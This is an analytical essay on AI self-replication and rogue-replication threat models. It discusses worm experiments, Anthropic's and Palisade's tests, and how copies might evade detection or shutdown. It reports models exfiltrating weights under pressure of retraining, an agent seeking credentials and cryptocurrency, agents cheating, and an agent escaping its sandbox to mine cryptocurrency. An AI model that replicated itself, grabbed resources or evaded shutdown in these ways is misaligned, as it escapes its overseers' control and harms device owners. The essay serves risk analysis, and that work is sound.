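These were easy targets. Each server had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The servers also had data-centre GPUs, which most computers don't. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the speed of improvement was new. That seems the right conclusion to draw, but improvement on an easy test is weak evidence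 of how quickly models will manage harder ones.

Two other experiments used a wider range of machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory worm from Toronto, which runs open-weight models on the machines it infects. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm reached an average of 20.4 of 33 machines in 15 week-long experiments. Only the more powerful machines could run the model, and they also ran it for copies of the worm on other machines. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm.

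Anthropic's researchers also ran a test on eight cloud computers that imitated Android machines, a setup closer to household devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for cheap devices to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate.

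Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline claimed. He has a good case, since the target machines required no login and the agents had instructions to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the directing model ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. It installed a much weaker 8-billion-parameter model on them. Those copies probably could not have done what GLM-5.2 had just done.

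Palisade showed models copying themselves, but only onto expensive servers. In Anthropic's test, a model spread a weaker model rather than itself, and did so on cloud computers that imitated cheap devices. Nobody has yet shown a model copying itself across the kinds of machines most people own. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge these limits and call their date a rough estimate.

### The argument about rogue replication

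METR, the organisation now investigating Anthropic's incidents, set out what it calls the rogue replication threat model in 2024. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat from people who misuse AI. Such an agent has to fund itself, since nobody is running it on purpose, and it has to survive attempts to stop it. Most doubts about the threat concern whether an agent could do one or the other of these.

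A hosted model is easy to stop. If a program on a million laptops sends its requests to one provider, the provider can close the account, and all million copies lose the ability to reason at once. This seems enough to stop the second kind of spread as long as it depends on an attentive provider. For closed models, it is also a serious obstacle to the third kind, because the developer holds the weights.

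The usual reply is that open-weight models need no provider and are not far behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. Guan and colleagues conclude that safeguards at AI companies, such as refusals and limits on use, are "structurally irrelevant" to a worm like theirs. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

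This reply is strong, but it proves less about laptops than it seems to. The open-weight models that are three months behind are the largest ones, which almost certainly need data-centre hardware too. Models that would fit on a typical home computer are further behind, so the three-month gap doesn't apply to the models that could run on the millions of badly protected household devices.

Infected machines are also poor places to run anything large. Owners switch laptops off, and a model that takes up most of the memory or keeps the fan running gives them a reason to look for the cause. Air and colleagues reply that capable models keep shrinking and more machines have suitable GPUs each year. They note that a top consumer graphics card can already run the two smaller Qwen models that succeeded. Both trends are real, but for now an ordinary computer is more useful for the things it gives access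 to, such as accounts, files and an innocent-looking address, than for its processor, and 911 S5 made its money from that kind of access.

An AI could then pay for computing elsewhere. That would get around the hardware problem, but the AI would again depend on an account that someone can close. Companies that rent out GPUs could check their customers more carefully, but there are many such companies, and it is hard to say how many would turn away a customer who pays on time.

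Once somebody finds one copy of a program, identical copies are easier to find. Koi Security connected ShadyPanda's extensions that way, and a model is harder to overlook than a browser extension. Air and colleagues reply that their agents set up each copy a little differently, which weakens any search for identical files. They also say that AI companies routinely move large models around, but in a home, a download of more than 100 GB followed by hours of heavy computing is unusual whatever the files look like. They add that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the typical organisation needs 10 days to detect an intruder.

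Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number only every few days. If it started on one device and doubled every three days, it would be on about ten devices after ten days and would take two months to reach two million. Defenders would have weeks to notice it, but for most of that time it would be on too few devices to be easily noticed. If they missed it, they would face the situation Zhou and Freeman describe, a population of copies with no central point to shut off. Patching devices and cancelling stolen credentials would still slow it down, as they did the npm worms.

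### Why an AI would want footholds

All of these tests measured ability, and in nearly all of them researchers told the model to replicate. There is much less evidence on whether a model would choose to replicate without being told to.

The best-documented real incidents suggest that the models had no plan of their own. Anthropic found that in its four incidents, including the malicious Python package, the models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given. It found no goals beyond that, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. In the UK government test, by contrast, agents invited other agents to cooperate and Mythos 5 disguised its code, though it too was apparently trying to finish an exercise. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has also reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

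Models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. The experiment is weak evidence about how often such reasons arise without researchers supplying them.

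Many people who worry about this do not think a model needs a goal of its own. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a model might grab more computing power simply because training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Money, accounts and computing power help with almost any task, so a model that pursues its task persistently enough may try to get them.

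In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider instead. Mythos 5 sought money only as a means of opening the account, but if it had taken someone's cryptocurrency, the owner would still have lost it. Live Science mentions another case, in which scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

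This view is a good explanation of reckless behaviour within a task but a weaker one of patience. A model trying to finish an exercise within 34 hours gains nothing from a useful program that stays harmless for a year and then changes. For the model to benefit from waiting, its assigned task would have to be long and open-ended, such as building a popular app and earning as much from it as possible. An agent with that task would have an ordinary commercial reason to want more users, more data about them and lasting access. ShadyPanda's operators may have had no other motive. Developers are training models for longer tasks, so this view may come to explain patience better.

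A person could also supply the motive. Air and colleagues treat the deliberate release of self-replicating agents by criminals or governments as a separate danger. It faces fewer obstacles because the operator can provide the money, the hardware and the first copy.

### Developers' own assessments

AI companies have begun to publish reports on whether their models might act against them. Anthropic's first, in summer 2025, assessed the "sabotage risk" of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that the models' autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model could hide a flaw in code it wrote for someone. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

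That judgement is now dated, because in Palisade's test Opus 4 produced a working copy in 6% of runs and Opus 4.6 did so in 81%. The claim that models can't set up a copy is therefore much less reassuring than it was. Anyone who is reassured instead by what models are inclined to do has to take account of Mythos 5.

Meanwhile, companies had relaxed their formal rules on autonomous replication. By May 2026, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic had dropped it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had moved it to a research category, so it no longer held up a release. Anthropic researchers warned about TV boxes five months later.

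METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run there without the company's knowledge or permission. An AI trying to run copies of itself would be far better off there than on other people's laptops, because the GPUs are there, the weights are already on the network, and a large model running for hours attracts no attention. Agents also write much of the code at these companies, so an AI would only have to get a hidden flaw past a reviewer, without first persuading users to install anything.
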